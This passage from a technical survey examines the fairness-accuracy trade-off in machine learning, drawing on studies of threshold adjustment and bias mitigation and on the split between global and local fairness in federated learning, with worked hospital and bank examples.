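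Fairness here means that owners of cheap and expensive homes pay the same share of their home's value in property tax, which differs from parity between demographic groups. The reason accuracy and fairness improve together is also specific to this kind of estimate. If two models have the same average estimate, the one with the lower squared error is also fairer as long as its estimates vary more, and better features tend to make estimates vary more. In a 2019 survey, only 16% of assessors' offices used regression-based valuation models, which left plenty of room for improvement. Smith and colleagues leave open whether better models would eventually reach a point where accuracy and fairness conflict.

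### Is fairness ever free?

Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, presents three theorems as evidence that achieving fairness requires explicit trade-offs. The first concerns a subgroup $b$ on which even the best rule makes some errors. Let $a_b^*$ be the lowest average cost that any rule can reach in the subgroup, $p_b$ the subgroup's share of the population, and $\varepsilon$ the average cost outside the subgroup divided by the average cost inside it. The average cost $a$ for the whole population then satisfies

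$$a\ge\varepsilon\,a_b^*\ \text{ if }\varepsilon\le1,\qquad a\ge(1-p_b)\,\varepsilon\,a_b^*\ \text{ if }\varepsilon>1.$$

The running example shows that Than's conclusion that "any decision rule is either bad or unfair" is too strong. If the cost is the error rate, both groups have a cost of 0.2, so $\varepsilon=1$ and the theorem implies an overall error of at least 0.2. The hospitals' classifier has exactly that error, and no rule based on the same score does better. Because the groups are equally hard to predict, equalizing their error rates does not lower accuracy.

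The theorem does imply that equalizing errors lowers accuracy when one group is harder to predict. If the lowest possible error were 0.1 in group A and 0.3 in group B, and the groups were the same size, the most accurate rule would have an overall error of 0.2. Because B's error cannot go below 0.3, equalizing the two would require raising A's error to at least 0.3.

Than also lists demographic parity and equalized odds as criteria that the framework covers. For demographic parity, the "cost" is being selected, and it is zero if the hospital selects nobody. The false positive rate is also zero in that case, and the false negative rate is zero if the hospital selects everyone. The first theorem assumes that the lowest possible cost is above zero, so it does not apply to any of these criteria.

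The second theorem concerns problems where a perfect rule exists but the developer has only a finite sample. Than proves that, for any learning method, some such problem gives an expected cost ratio of at least one quarter (with a minimum value for the denominator, to avoid dividing by zero). This bound shows that no method can guarantee very low errors outside the subgroup on every possible problem. It does not rule out equal errors, which would give a ratio of 1. Because it is a worst-case result, more data could still help with a particular problem, as with the poorer B records.

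According to the third theorem, a disparity can persist no matter how much data there is if the model is too simple to represent an accurate rule for one group. For example, a linear model might miss a risk that is high for both the youngest and the oldest B patients. A more flexible model could reduce the errors in B without increasing those in A, so here fairness and accuracy can improve together.

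## What mitigation costs when all the data are in one place

Theory can explain why equalizing groups lowers accuracy, but measuring the loss on real data requires experiments. The studies below pool their data, so none of the loss comes from dividing records among hospitals or phones, and their results can serve as a baseline for federated methods. The reported losses range from less than one percentage point to 16, partly because the studies measured different things.

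### Programmes with a fixed number of places

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) found that mitigation caused almost no loss of accuracy in four settings where an organization can help only a limited number of people. One model selected 500 people in a Kansas county for mental health outreach, based on their risk of going to jail within a year. The others selected apartment buildings in San Jose for safety inspections, 10,000 students in El Salvador at risk of dropping out, and 1,000 classroom projects on a donation website that might miss their funding targets.

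They measured performance by precision, which is the PPV of the list. Their fairness criterion was equal opportunity, so they compared TPRs, for example between white and non-white people in Kansas. To close the TPR gaps, they gave each group its own score threshold while keeping the length of the list fixed. They set the thresholds on data from one period and tested them on data from a later period.

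Without a correction, the true positive rate in Kansas was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and the disparity among the Salvadoran students reached 250%. Group thresholds reduced the disparities substantially and changed precision by at most one percentage point, or five people on a list of 500. None of the changes in precision was statistically significant, but a significance test can miss a small loss when there are few test periods, as in El Salvador.

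Rodolfa and colleagues suggest two reasons why the loss of accuracy was small. When places are scarce, the people just above and just below the threshold all have a fairly high risk, so swapping some for others lowers accuracy only slightly. Suppose a programme takes 40 places from people with a 52% risk in one group and gives them to people with a 48% risk in the other. On average it reaches 1.6 fewer people who need it, which lowers precision by 0.3 percentage points on a list of 500. The models may also have been about equally good for each group. They did not test either explanation directly, and in Kansas the loss was just as small at every list length they tried, so scarcity may matter less than they supposed.

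*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), a later study of a similar problem, had less encouraging results. It used 168,550 student records from an Ontario college to predict which students would not finish their programme, so that advisers could contact them. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues treated the model as a vendor's product that the college could not inspect or retrain, and tested six ways of correcting its predictions. The corrections shifted disparities without consistently reducing them. Two of the corrections favoured groups that were already better off, because they used group size to decide who was disadvantaged. Such a rule would treat international students as disadvantaged because they were the smaller residency group, even though the model gave them the highest predicted success rates. Rodolfa and colleagues avoided this mistake by deciding in advance which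 groups to compare and setting the thresholds for that one comparison.

### Seventeen methods on five datasets

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reported accuracy losses much more often in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*. They applied 17 pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing methods to five standard datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German credit records, a Portuguese bank's marketing data and an American medical survey. They split people by sex, race or age to create eight prediction tasks and trained seven models for each. Accuracy fell significantly in 66% of the 938 combinations of method, task and model.

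The methods also often failed to improve fairness. The gap in selection rates shrank significantly in 59% of the combinations, the gap in true positive rates in 52%, and the gap in overall error rates in only 24%. Across several measures, the methods made both fairness and performance worse in a quarter of cases.

Results varied widely by method. Reweighting, which gives some training records more weight than others, significantly lowered performance in 27% of cases. A method that rewrites the features to hide group membership had a large negative effect on performance in 89%. One version of the calibrated post-processing that Pleiss and colleagues proposed worsened both fairness and performance in 68%.

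These percentages show how often performance fell, but even a tiny fall can be statistically significant because Chen and colleagues repeated every combination 50 times. They also define "large" effects relative to the variation between runs, so if accuracy normally varies by 0.3 points, a fall of 0.3 points counts as large. Later researchers have also questioned two of the five datasets. COMPAS has serious measurement problems, and the German credit records cover only 1,000 people from the 1970s and don't reliably record their sex.

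*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on the same datasets, examined which groups gained and which lost. Earlier studies of image and language models had found levelling down. On tabular data (records in rows and columns), the eight methods tested usually shifted benefits from some groups to others instead. Reweighting, for instance, lowered the average selection rate from 48.9% to 44.6% for the groups that the original models favoured, and raised it from 34.8% to 38.5% for the other groups. Part of this increase came from wrongly selecting more people, since false positive rates also rose.

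They then applied one method only to the disadvantaged group. This kept the benefits for that group without taking any from the other, at about the same overall accuracy. The overall selection rate was only about one percentage point higher than when they applied the method to everyone. A lender that can approve a few more loans could do this, but hospitals with exactly 820 places could not.

### Giving every method the same starting point

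Hundreds of papers claimed to improve on the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues, which sets a separate threshold for each group. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) found two common flaws in the comparisons. Researchers usually required post-processing to equalize error rates exactly across groups, but allowed other methods to leave some difference. They also compared methods built on different models, so a new method could appear better only because it started from more accurate scores.

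Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program that lets post-processing leave a gap of any chosen size between groups' error rates. To compare the underlying models, they set the group thresholds of each model trained for fairness to maximize accuracy, ignoring fairness, which they call unprocessing. Suppose a fair model is 80% accurate and an ordinary one is 82% accurate but has a larger gap. If unprocessing raises the fair model only to 81%, the ordinary model has the better scores, and post-processing it to the fair model's original gap will probably leave it at least 80% accurate.

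Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models, mostly on American census surveys with 0.6 to 2.3 million records per task, to predict outcomes such as income, employment and health insurance. They measured fairness by equalized odds, in most cases across four racial groups. On every task, post-processing the most accurate model gave accuracy at least as high as any other model's at the same gap between groups, within the margin of error. In three of the five main census tasks, that most accurate model came from a pre- or in-processing method. Such methods can therefore help, but they attribute the benefit to better scores.

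Their result identifies which method to use, but not how much accuracy would be lost for a given reduction in disparity. It also covers only tabular data. *Where to Intervene?*, a 2026 benchmark, supports the result under harder conditions. Its models were trained on synthetic records generated with differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to protect individuals. In this benchmark, post-processing came closer than pre-processing to the ideal combination of fairness and performance in 73% of 11,088 comparisons.

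On images, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) also found that well-tuned ordinary training could match or beat specialized fairness methods, and that no method was best on every dataset. On tabular data, *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) found that conventional mitigation consistently outperformed methods that try to make a language model's predictions fairer through its prompt and the examples in it.

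### When there is little disparity to remove

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested whether threshold adjustment works equally well everywhere. The study applied one tool from the Fairlearn software library to two or three standard models in each of eight evaluations, in areas such as criminal justice, lending, health care and education. When the tool was set to equalize selection rates, it reduced the gap between groups in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap started above 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it started below 5 points.

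The figure for large gaps has several weaknesses, and correcting most of them makes the tool look better. Two of the eight evaluations use the same law school data, and counting that data once leaves 6 successes in 11 cases or 7 in 12. Four of the five failures come from tiny groups. One group in the COMPAS test data had a single member, so its selection rate could only be 0% or 100%. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, all four became improvements.

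The fifth failure involved a random forest that predicted students' results. Narla had chosen the thresholds on the same records that trained the model. A random forest fits its training records almost perfectly, so thresholds that work on them may not work on new people. The gap in selection rates rose from 23.5 to 36.3 points. With thresholds chosen on separate records, the gap fell to 0.7 points.

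The evidence that adjustment harms nearly fair models is weaker, since all four cases come from two lending datasets:

| Data and model | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Farm loans, logistic regression | 0.5 points | 1.6 points |
| Farm loans, gradient boosting | 0.9 points | 3.1 points |
| Consumer loans, logistic regression | 1.8 points | 1.9 points |
| Consumer loans, gradient boosting | 2.4 points | 1.8 points |

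One of the three increases is only a tenth of a point. The largest also depends on the measure of disparity. In that case, the groups are types of business, and the gradient boosting model originally predicted default for about 2% of each, which left little room for a gap in percentage points. After the adjustment, it predicted default for 16% to 19%. The ratio between the predicted default rates for partnerships and corporations moved closer to 1, from 0.65 to 1.04. Still, when the true gap is close to zero, small errors in estimating the thresholds can easily create a new one, so it makes sense to measure the gap before making any adjustment.

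Narla could calculate how much mitigation reduced accuracy in five evaluations. On the law school data, logistic regression lost 14.8 points, gradient boosting 15.9, and a random forest 1.0. The medical survey models lost between 7.1 and 13.3 points, and the COMPAS and census income models lost 3.5 or less.

These figures overstate how much fairness reduces accuracy, because the tool also changed the objective. The original models used the standard 50% threshold, but the tool maximized balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy among people with the outcome and among people without it. If a fifth of borrowers default, balanced accuracy is highest when a lender flags everyone whose risk is above 20%, instead of 50%. Ordinary accuracy would then fall even without a fairness constraint. In the consumer loan data, gradient boosting went from predicting default for under 4% of borrowers to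 about 40% in every income group. Narla did not run an unconstrained model that maximized balanced accuracy, so the two effects cannot be separated.

### Adding information instead of a constraint

Smith and colleagues made their property-tax models fairer by adding information about each home, without imposing any fairness constraint. The simpler models used three characteristics of each home, such as its size and age, and the richer ones used up to 12 more. The extra characteristics significantly improved both accuracy and fairness in 907 of 2,059 counties.

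A harder test started from the assessments that counties already use. Smith and colleagues trained one model to predict sale prices from the current assessment and the date of sale, and another that also used census data about the neighbourhood, such as education and unemployment. Adding the census data changed both measures significantly in only 238 of 1,619 counties, but both improved in 229 of those 238. Although the features did not include race, assessed values fell on average and accuracy rose in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black.

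Correcting errors does not always improve fairness. Homeowners can appeal a property tax assessment that is too high, and in Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals can therefore make assessments more accurate on average while shifting more of the tax onto the owners of cheap homes.

Something similar to the property-tax result can happen with images. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, training on randomly altered copies of the images improved both accuracy and fairness on several datasets, although the technique was not designed as a fairness method.

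### Why the measured costs differ

| Study | Fairness goal | Performance measure | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodolfa and colleagues | Equal TPRs | Precision of a fixed-length list | Best of many settings |
| Chen and colleagues (17 methods) | Varies by method | Eleven measures, including accuracy | Default or standard settings |
| Cruz and Hardt | Equalized odds | Accuracy | Most accurate of up to 1,000 models |
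| Narla | Demographic parity or equalized odds | Accuracy | Default settings |
| Smith and colleagues | Tax in proportion to value | Percentage error in price | Few features, or current assessments |

A mitigation method can look much worse under one fairness criterion than under another. Chen and colleagues tested a post-processing method that changes the predictions closest to the threshold. When they tuned it to equalize selection rates, it worsened both accuracy and the gap in selection rates in only 1.3% of cases. When fairness was measured by the gaps in TPR and FPR instead, the same version worsened both fairness and accuracy in 22.6% of cases.

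For demographic parity, the accuracy lost also depends on how much base rates differ between groups. An average over many tasks mixes large and small differences, so it is a poor guide to the loss at any one hospital or bank. The number of groups also matters. The most accurate income model in Cruz and Hardt's experiments had an error-rate gap of 38 points across four racial groups, but the corresponding gap was 16 points when they used only the two largest groups.

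Group thresholds require knowing each person's group, while many pre-processing and in-processing methods produce a rule that does not. Comparing them is useful only where the decision-maker may use that information. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) note in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* that some people think American courts should examine algorithms for disparate treatment, or intentional discrimination, if they use protected attributes. A lender that must avoid using these attributes can't assume that the accuracy losses Cruz and Hardt found will apply.

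The same loss can look large or small depending on the performance measure. Suppose precision fell by one percentage point on the list of 10,000 Salvadoran students. The list would miss 100 more students who go on to drop out and include 100 more who do not. Those 200 extra mistakes among about 300,000 students would lower overall accuracy by 0.07 percentage points. The loss might seem negligible in a study that reported only accuracy, but the ministry would reach 100 fewer students who needed help.

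The measured loss of accuracy also depends on how well the unconstrained model was tuned. If a fair model is 80% accurate, mitigation seems to raise accuracy by 2 points compared with an untuned model at 78%, but to lower it by 2 points compared with a tuned model at 82%. Using default settings, as Chen and colleagues did, can therefore understate the loss.

In American employment law, a worker who challenges a hiring model may have to prove that a less discriminatory alternative with comparable performance exists. Such an alternative exists if the employer's model falls well short of the best available trade-off between fairness and accuracy, but finding it could mean training a model as large as the employer's. Cen and colleagues derive a formula that estimates the best trade-off between demographic parity and prediction loss from as few as seven small models, but they have tested it only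 on synthetic data.

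## How uneven data separate global from local fairness

The experiments in the previous section each measured disparity on one pooled population. When data are divided unevenly between clients, a model can be fair at every client and unfair overall, or the reverse. Training can also spread a disparity from some clients to others, because they share the parameters they learn.

### Fair at every hospital, unfair overall

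Suppose two hospitals use the same model to predict complications. It has a TPR of 0.9 at the first hospital and 0.6 at the second, perhaps because the second keeps poorer records. Within each hospital the TPR is the same for groups A and B, so both hospitals satisfy equal opportunity. But the groups tend to go to different hospitals. Of the patients who will have complications, 80% of those in A and only 20% of those in B are at the first hospital. The global TPRs are

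$$\text{TPR}_A=0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.6=0.84,\qquad \text{TPR}_B=0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.6=0.66.$$

The local disparities are zero and the global disparity is 18 percentage points. The model misses more B patients because more of them go to the hospital where it works badly.

In general, a group's global TPR is a weighted average of its local TPRs. The weight $w_{g,k}=P(K=k\mid Y=1,G=g)$ is the share of group $g$'s positive cases that are at client $k$:

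$$\text{TPR}_g=\sum_k w_{g,k}\,\text{TPR}_{g,k}.$$

Subtracting one group's average from the other's and rearranging gives

$$\text{TPR}_A-\text{TPR}_B=\underbrace{\sum_k w_{A,k}\,(\text{TPR}_{A,k}-\text{TPR}_{B,k})}_{\text{gaps within clients}}+\underbrace{\sum_k (w_{A,k}-w_{B,k})\,\text{TPR}_{B,k}}_{\text{differences between clients}}.$$

In the example, the gaps within clients are zero and the between-client part is $(0.8-0.2)\times(0.9-0.6)=0.18$. The between-client part would be zero if both groups were spread across the hospitals in the same way, or if the model worked equally well at both hospitals. The same formula holds for selection rates, with $w_{g,k}$ as the share of all members of group $g$ who are at client $k$. Each client can compute its contribution to the global gap from its own counts and the overall group totals. *FairFed* uses this to give a server the global gap through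 a protocol that reveals only the sum of the contributions.

A university can accept men and women at different rates overall even when each department accepts them at the same rate. In an example from *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2023), one department accepts 20% of both male and female applicants, and another accepts 80% of both. Ninety of the 100 women apply to the stricter department, and 90 of the 100 men apply to the other. The university therefore accepts 26% of women and 74% of men, which is an instance of Simpson's paradox.

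Disparities at different hospitals can also cancel when the data are pooled. Suppose the model finds 90% of A's complications and 60% of B's at the first hospital, and the reverse at the second. If each group's complications are split evenly between the hospitals, both global TPRs are 75%. A regulator who looked only at the pooled figures would miss the 30-point gap at each hospital.

Wang and colleagues prove that a server cannot recover the global disparity by averaging the local ones, whatever weights it uses. They also prove that, for demographic parity and equal opportunity, the global disparity is at most $\alpha+\beta$ if no client's disparity exceeds $\alpha$. Here $\beta$ is the largest proportional difference between any client's ratio of A to B and the overall ratio. For equal opportunity, the ratio counts only people with the outcome. If every client's ratio is within 5% of the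 overall one and no local disparity exceeds 2 points, the global disparity is at most 7 points.

The limit is not very informative when clients differ a lot. If the two groups have equally many complications in the two-hospital example, the ratio is 4 to 1 at the first hospital and 1 to 1 overall, so $\beta=3$, or 300 percentage points. The formula above gives a tighter limit. Differences between clients can add at most the share of one group that would have to change hospitals to match the other group's distribution, times the difference between the highest and lowest local rates. Here that is $0.6\times0.3=0.18$, or 18 percentage points, which equals the true gap.

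The best remedy in the example would be to raise the second hospital's TPR to 0.9, which would make the model fair both locally and globally. If that is impossible, the hospitals could lower the first hospital's TPR to 0.6, which is levelling down. They could also lower A's TPR by 18 percentage points at both hospitals, which would equalize the global TPRs at 0.66. This would satisfy a rule that required only global fairness, but A patients would then have a lower TPR than B patients at each hospital.

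### Disparity as information

Hamman and Dutta study the relationship between global and local fairness by measuring disparity in bits of information, which they can then split into parts. Their measure is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. If half of all patients are in group A, uncertainty about a patient's group is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. A decision that always revealed the group would remove the whole bit, and a decision unrelated to the group would remove none. The formula is

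$$I(G;\hat Y)=\sum_{g,\hat y}P(g,\hat y)\,\log_2\frac{P(g,\hat y)}{P(g)\,P(\hat y)}.$$

When the group and the decision are independent, every fraction equals 1 and every logarithm equals 0, so zero mutual information is the same as demographic parity. In the running example, with selection rates of 50% and 32%, the mutual information is 0.024 bits. It is small despite the 18-point gap because learning that the model selected a patient only raises the probability that the patient is in A from 50% to 61%. Hamman and Dutta also prove that the gap in selection rates is at most $\sqrt{0.5\,I}\,/\,(2a(1-a))$, where $a$ is one group's share of the population. In the running example, this bound is 22 points.

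They define global disparity as $I(G;\hat Y)$ and local disparity as the conditional mutual information

$$I(G;\hat Y\mid K)=\sum_k P(K=k)\,I(G;\hat Y\mid K=k),$$

which averages the clients' disparities in proportion to their size. (Their own symbols are $Z$ for the group and $S$ for the client.) The local disparity is zero only if every client satisfies demographic parity. Because it is an average, though, it can hide a serious problem at a small client. A hospital with 1% of the patients adds at most 0.01 bits, even if it selects all of its A patients and none of its B patients. Conditioning on the true outcome as well would give corresponding measures for equalized odds.

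### Unique, redundant and masked disparity

The decision and the client's identity can each carry information about a person's group, and this information may overlap. For example, a person's postcode and county reveal some of the same information about race. Partial information decomposition, a technique from information theory, separates the overlap from the rest. Hamman and Dutta use it to define three quantities.

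- **Unique disparity** is information about the group that the decision carries and the client's identity does not.
- **Redundant disparity** is information about the group that the decision and the client's identity both carry.
- **Masked disparity** is information about the group that appears only when one knows both the decision and the client.

To calculate the unique disparity, one considers every joint distribution $Q$ of group, decision and client that keeps two things as they really are: how the decision relates to the group, and how the client relates to the group. The unique disparity $U$ is the smallest local disparity among these distributions:

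$$U=\min_Q I_Q(G;\hat Y\mid K).$$

The redundant disparity $R$ and the masked disparity $M$ are what remain of the global and local disparities:

$$I(G;\hat Y)=U+R,\qquad I(G;\hat Y\mid K)=U+M.$$

None of the three can be negative. Hamman and Dutta illustrate them with two banks that decide on loans for equal numbers of men and women.

| What the banks do | Local | Global | Unique | Redundant | Masked |
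|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both approve all men and no women | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One approves everyone, the other nobody | 0 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
| One approves only men, the other only women | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When both banks approve only men, and men and women are spread evenly between them, knowing an applicant's bank does not help predict their sex, but the decision reveals it completely, both at each bank and overall.

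In the second row, men make up 90% of customers at the bank that approves everyone, and women make up 90% at the other bank. Each bank treats its male and female customers the same, so the local disparity is zero. But across both banks, 90% of men and 10% of women get loans. Knowing whether a customer was approved gives the same information about gender as knowing which bank they used, so all of the disparity is redundant.

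In the third row, half of all men and half of all women get loans if the banks are the same size and have the same mix of customers. Knowing only that an applicant was approved, or only which bank they used, tells you nothing about their sex, but knowing both tells you their sex with certainty.

### When one kind of fairness implies the other

Hamman and Dutta's main theorems follow directly from the two equations. If a model is locally fair, $U$ and $M$ are both zero, so the global disparity equals the redundant disparity $R$, and the model is globally fair only if $R$ is also zero. If a model is globally fair, $U$ and $R$ are both zero, so the local disparity equals the masked disparity $M$, and the model is locally fair only if $M$ is also zero.

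Redundant disparity cannot exceed $I(G;K)$, the information that the client's identity carries about the group, so it is zero if every client has the same mix of groups. Hospitals can't usually choose their patients, so Hamman and Dutta look for a condition that developers can influence. They prove that redundant disparity is also zero if there is no masked disparity and the model selects people at the same overall rate at every client. A locally fair model has no masked disparity, so it is also globally fair if its selection rates are equal across clients. The same two conditions, an equal mix of groups or equal selection rates, appeared in the arithmetic for the two hospitals. However, equal selection rates may reduce accuracy if the outcome is more common at some clients.

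Masked disparity is zero if knowing the client adds no information about a person's group once the decision is known. Hamman and Dutta add that the local disparity is always below the global one if and only if masked disparity is zero. The "only if" is too strong because, by the two equations, the local disparity is smaller whenever $M$ is smaller than $R$. In several of their experiments, it is smaller even though $M$ is above zero.

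The names of the three parts can also mislead someone looking for the cause of a disparity. Suppose one hospital has 900 A patients and 100 B patients, another has 100 and 900, and the model selects 50% of A patients and 32% of B patients at each. The unique disparity is zero, even though the gap is 18 points at both hospitals and overall. This is because a rule that ignored the group and selected 52.25% of patients at the first hospital and 29.75% at the second would produce the same global selection rates, so the minimum over $Q$ is zero. All of the global disparity (0.024 bits) then counts as redundant and all of the local disparity (0.009 bits) as masked.

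The local figure is lower than the global one, although the gap in percentage points is the same, because a patient's group is easier to guess at a hospital where nine patients in ten belong to one group, so knowing the decision removes less uncertainty about it. A hospital trying to find out where to intervene would do better to use the weighted-average formula, which attributes all 18 points to gaps within the hospitals.

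### The best accuracy under both limits

Hamman and Dutta also ask how accurate a model can be if its global disparity must stay below $\varepsilon_g$ and its local disparity below $\varepsilon_l$. They choose a joint distribution $Q$ of group, client, outcome and decision that solves

$$\min_Q P_Q(\hat Y\ne Y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I_Q(G;\hat Y)\le\varepsilon_g,\quad I_Q(G;\hat Y\mid K)\le\varepsilon_l.$$

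$Q$ must keep the real numbers of people for each combination of group, client and outcome, so only the decisions can vary. With two groups and two clients, this leaves eight unknowns: a TPR and an FPR for each group at each client. The error is linear in these unknowns and both disparities are convex, so the program is convex and standard software can find its true minimum. The clients have to share only counts.

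Without further restrictions, the program permits perfect prediction, even if no real model could achieve it from the available features. In the running example, if the program requires zero global disparity but does not limit local disparity, the maximum accuracy is 85%, which matches the 15-point loss calculated earlier for a perfect model. The hospitals' actual classifier lost only 5.4 points when they turned away A patients at random, but it started from 80%. The program therefore gives an upper limit on accuracy and does not estimate how much accuracy a real classifier would lose.

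Hamman and Dutta solved the program for synthetic data with two features, divided between clients in three ways. When each client had the same mix of groups, tightening either limit reduced the maximum accuracy. When 90% of each client's people came from one group, almost all of the loss in accuracy came from the global limit. No model that was completely fair both globally and locally could be more than 64% accurate. In the third split, having the outcome was correlated with belonging to one group at one client and to the other group at the other client. An accurate model could then be globally fair while being very unfair at each client, so the loss came mainly from the local limit.

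On the Adult income data, they restricted the program to rules derived from a model already trained with FedAvg. These rules could keep the model's predictions, reverse them, or accept or reject people at random, with different probabilities for men and women. The restriction gives a more realistic estimate of what post-processing could achieve with that model, though a better model might achieve more. They split the data in a way that produced mostly masked disparity and some redundant disparity, so accuracy depended on both limits. Methods that enforce both global and local fairness, such as the one by Zhang and colleagues, face accuracy ceilings of this kind.

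### Local corrections on unevenly divided data

Hamman and Dutta divided the Adult data between two clients in the same three ways and trained a small neural network with FedAvg. They then repeated the training with a penalty for demographic disparity, which each client calculated from its own data.

| How the data are divided | Local | Global | Local with penalty | Global with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
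| Men and women spread evenly | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| One client 90% women | 0.001 | 0.043 | 0.011 | 0.063 |
| Opposite links between sex and income | 0.176 | 0.032 | 0.094 | 0.042 |

With an even split, the local penalty removed most of both disparities. When 90% of one client's people were women, it increased both. Hamman and Dutta say the penalty also made matters worse in the last split, but there it nearly halved the local disparity while raising the global one. They reported one penalty strength, chosen to keep accuracy similar, so a stronger or weaker penalty might have had different effects.

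Another experiment varied the share of women at one client from 10% to 66%. Women make up a third of the data, so 33% gives both clients the same mix. The global disparity stayed between 0.032 and 0.041 bits, and accuracy between 86.4% and 87.3%. All of the disparity was unique when both clients had the same mix, but none of it was at 10% or 66%. A server that tracked only the global disparity would therefore have detected little change, even though a local correction can work well in one case and fail in the other.

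### How training spreads disparity

The clients' data affect which model the clients end up with, as well as how a given model's disparity appears at each level. Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, studied this with American census records, treating the 50 states and Puerto Rico as 51 clients, each with 1,000 training records and 2,000 test records. They trained small neural networks in three ways: separately on each client's data, with FedAvg, and on all the data pooled. They measured each model on every client's own test data and averaged the results over clients and five runs.

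| Average gap in selection rates, in percentage points | Own data | FedAvg | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 16.7 | 21.7 | 20.3 |
| Income, by race | 32.1 | 32.2 | 30.7 |
| Employment, by sex | 5.4 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Employment, by race | 28.7 | 24.1 | 24.0 |
| Public health insurance, by sex | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Public health insurance, by race | 10.8 | 7.2 | 7.9 |

On the income task, FedAvg raised accuracy from 73.8% to 78.5% compared with training alone, but widened the gap between men and women by 5 points. Chang and Shokri attribute the extra disparity to the federated algorithm. The table supports only part of this, because pooling the data without federated training widened the gap by 3.6 points, leaving a difference of 1.4 points between FedAvg and pooled training. On the other two tasks, joining the federation reduced the average gap. The mix of groups varied more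 between clients in the income data, which may explain why the gap widened only there.

Uneven data may not be the only cause. Chang and Shokri also divided celebrity photographs among clients at random and trained models to predict age. The equalized-odds gap between men and women was 26.4 points with FedAvg and 22.2 with pooled data, though the pooled result varied considerably between runs. On the income data, four other federated algorithms gave almost the same gaps as FedAvg. A fifth, Scaffold, gave smaller gaps, but its accuracy was only 69.5%, lower than that of clients training alone.

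The averages don't show the large differences between clients. States whose own models had large gaps usually got a fairer model by joining, and states whose own models had small gaps got a less fair one. Some of this correlation is automatic because every client receives the same model, so one that starts with a large gap has more room to improve. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the biased clients made the others' models less fair.

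To test for that, Chang and Shokri recalculated each round's average model without client $i$'s update and checked how much the gap at client $j$ changed. They added up these changes over all rounds to get the influence of $i$ on $j$. Clients with larger gaps in their own models tended to make the shared model less fair for others, and clients with smaller gaps tended to make it fairer. The harm from the five most biased clients kept accumulating throughout training. This is better evidence that bias spreads, although removing an update from one round's average is not the same as retraining without that client.

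The effect works through averaging. Suppose ten hospitals of equal size start a round with a model that gives no weight to sex. Local training leaves the weight at 0 in nine hospitals and raises it to 2 in the tenth. The average is 0.2, so all ten start the next round with a model that uses sex. The nine may reduce the weight again, but the tenth raises it back up. Chang and Shokri found this pattern in the income model. At the most biased client, local training increased the gap and averaging reduced it, while the opposite happened at the least biased client.

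The disparity traces to the 104 parameters, out of 1,792, that process a person's sex in the network's first layer. Multiplying these by 0.1 after training reduced the gap in selection rates from 21.7 to 6.7 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. Multiplying them by 10 widened the gap to 78 points and reduced accuracy to 67%. Changing other parameters in that layer had little effect on the gap.

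The repair was easy because the model took sex as an input, and shrinking the parameters for that input almost removes it from the model. Many lenders and employers could not use such a model. If sex affects a model's predictions only indirectly, through occupation or working hours, the disparity may be spread over many more parameters. Chang and Shokri left that case to future work.

### Later evidence on who gains from joining

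Heilmann, Corbucci and colleagues (2025), in *FeDa4Fair*, also used income data from the 51 census clients. For most clients, the FedAvg model had larger gaps in selection rates by both sex and race than a model trained on the client's own data. They had removed some records to make the clients' biases stronger and more varied, so the result is a stress test, not an estimate of how often this happens. Among racial groups, joining the federation did the most harm to small ones, such as Native Americans and Alaska Natives. A regulator who checks only whether the average gap has fallen could miss this harm.

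*Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (2026) extends the concern to large pretrained models that clients adapt to their own data. It argues that averaging updates from clients with opposite biases can produce a model more biased than any single client's. The biases may not cancel because FedAvg averages parameters, which in a neural network is not the same as averaging predictions.

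In *Benefits of the Federation?* (Corbucci, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2025), the models did not receive sex, marital status or race as inputs. Half of the 20 clients had data with a large disparity by sex, and the other half by marital status, partly because the researchers had removed records to create this conflict. Each client could train a fairness-constrained model on its own data or join a federation that used one of three fairness methods. For most clients, the local model reduced disparity more. More clients gained accuracy than fairness by joining. Clients had up to 20,000 training records each, compared with 1,000 in Chang and Shokri's experiments, so they needed other clients' data less. Corbucci and colleagues recommend that clients train their own fair model and compare it with the shared one before adopting the latter. They did not trace the disparity through the parameters, so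 their results do not show whether it spreads through features that correlate with sex or marital status.

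## Reducing bias while training one shared model

Hospitals that want a fair shared model have to reduce its bias without seeing each other's patient data. Most methods keep FedAvg's rounds but change how much weight each patient, group or hospital gets in training. They differ in which disparity they reduce and in how much the hospitals must reveal about their patients.

### Why a disparity does not split across clients

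FedAvg relies on the fact that the total loss is a sum over people. Each hospital can work out how to lower the loss for its own patients, and adding up the results shows how to lower the total. A disparity is a difference between ratios. Suppose hospital $k$ has $P_{g,k}$ patients in group $g$ with complications, and the model finds $TP_{g,k}$ of them. The global gap in true positive rates is

$$F=\frac{\sum_k TP_{A,k}}{\sum_k P_{A,k}}-\frac{\sum_k TP_{B,k}}{\sum_k P_{B,k}}.$$

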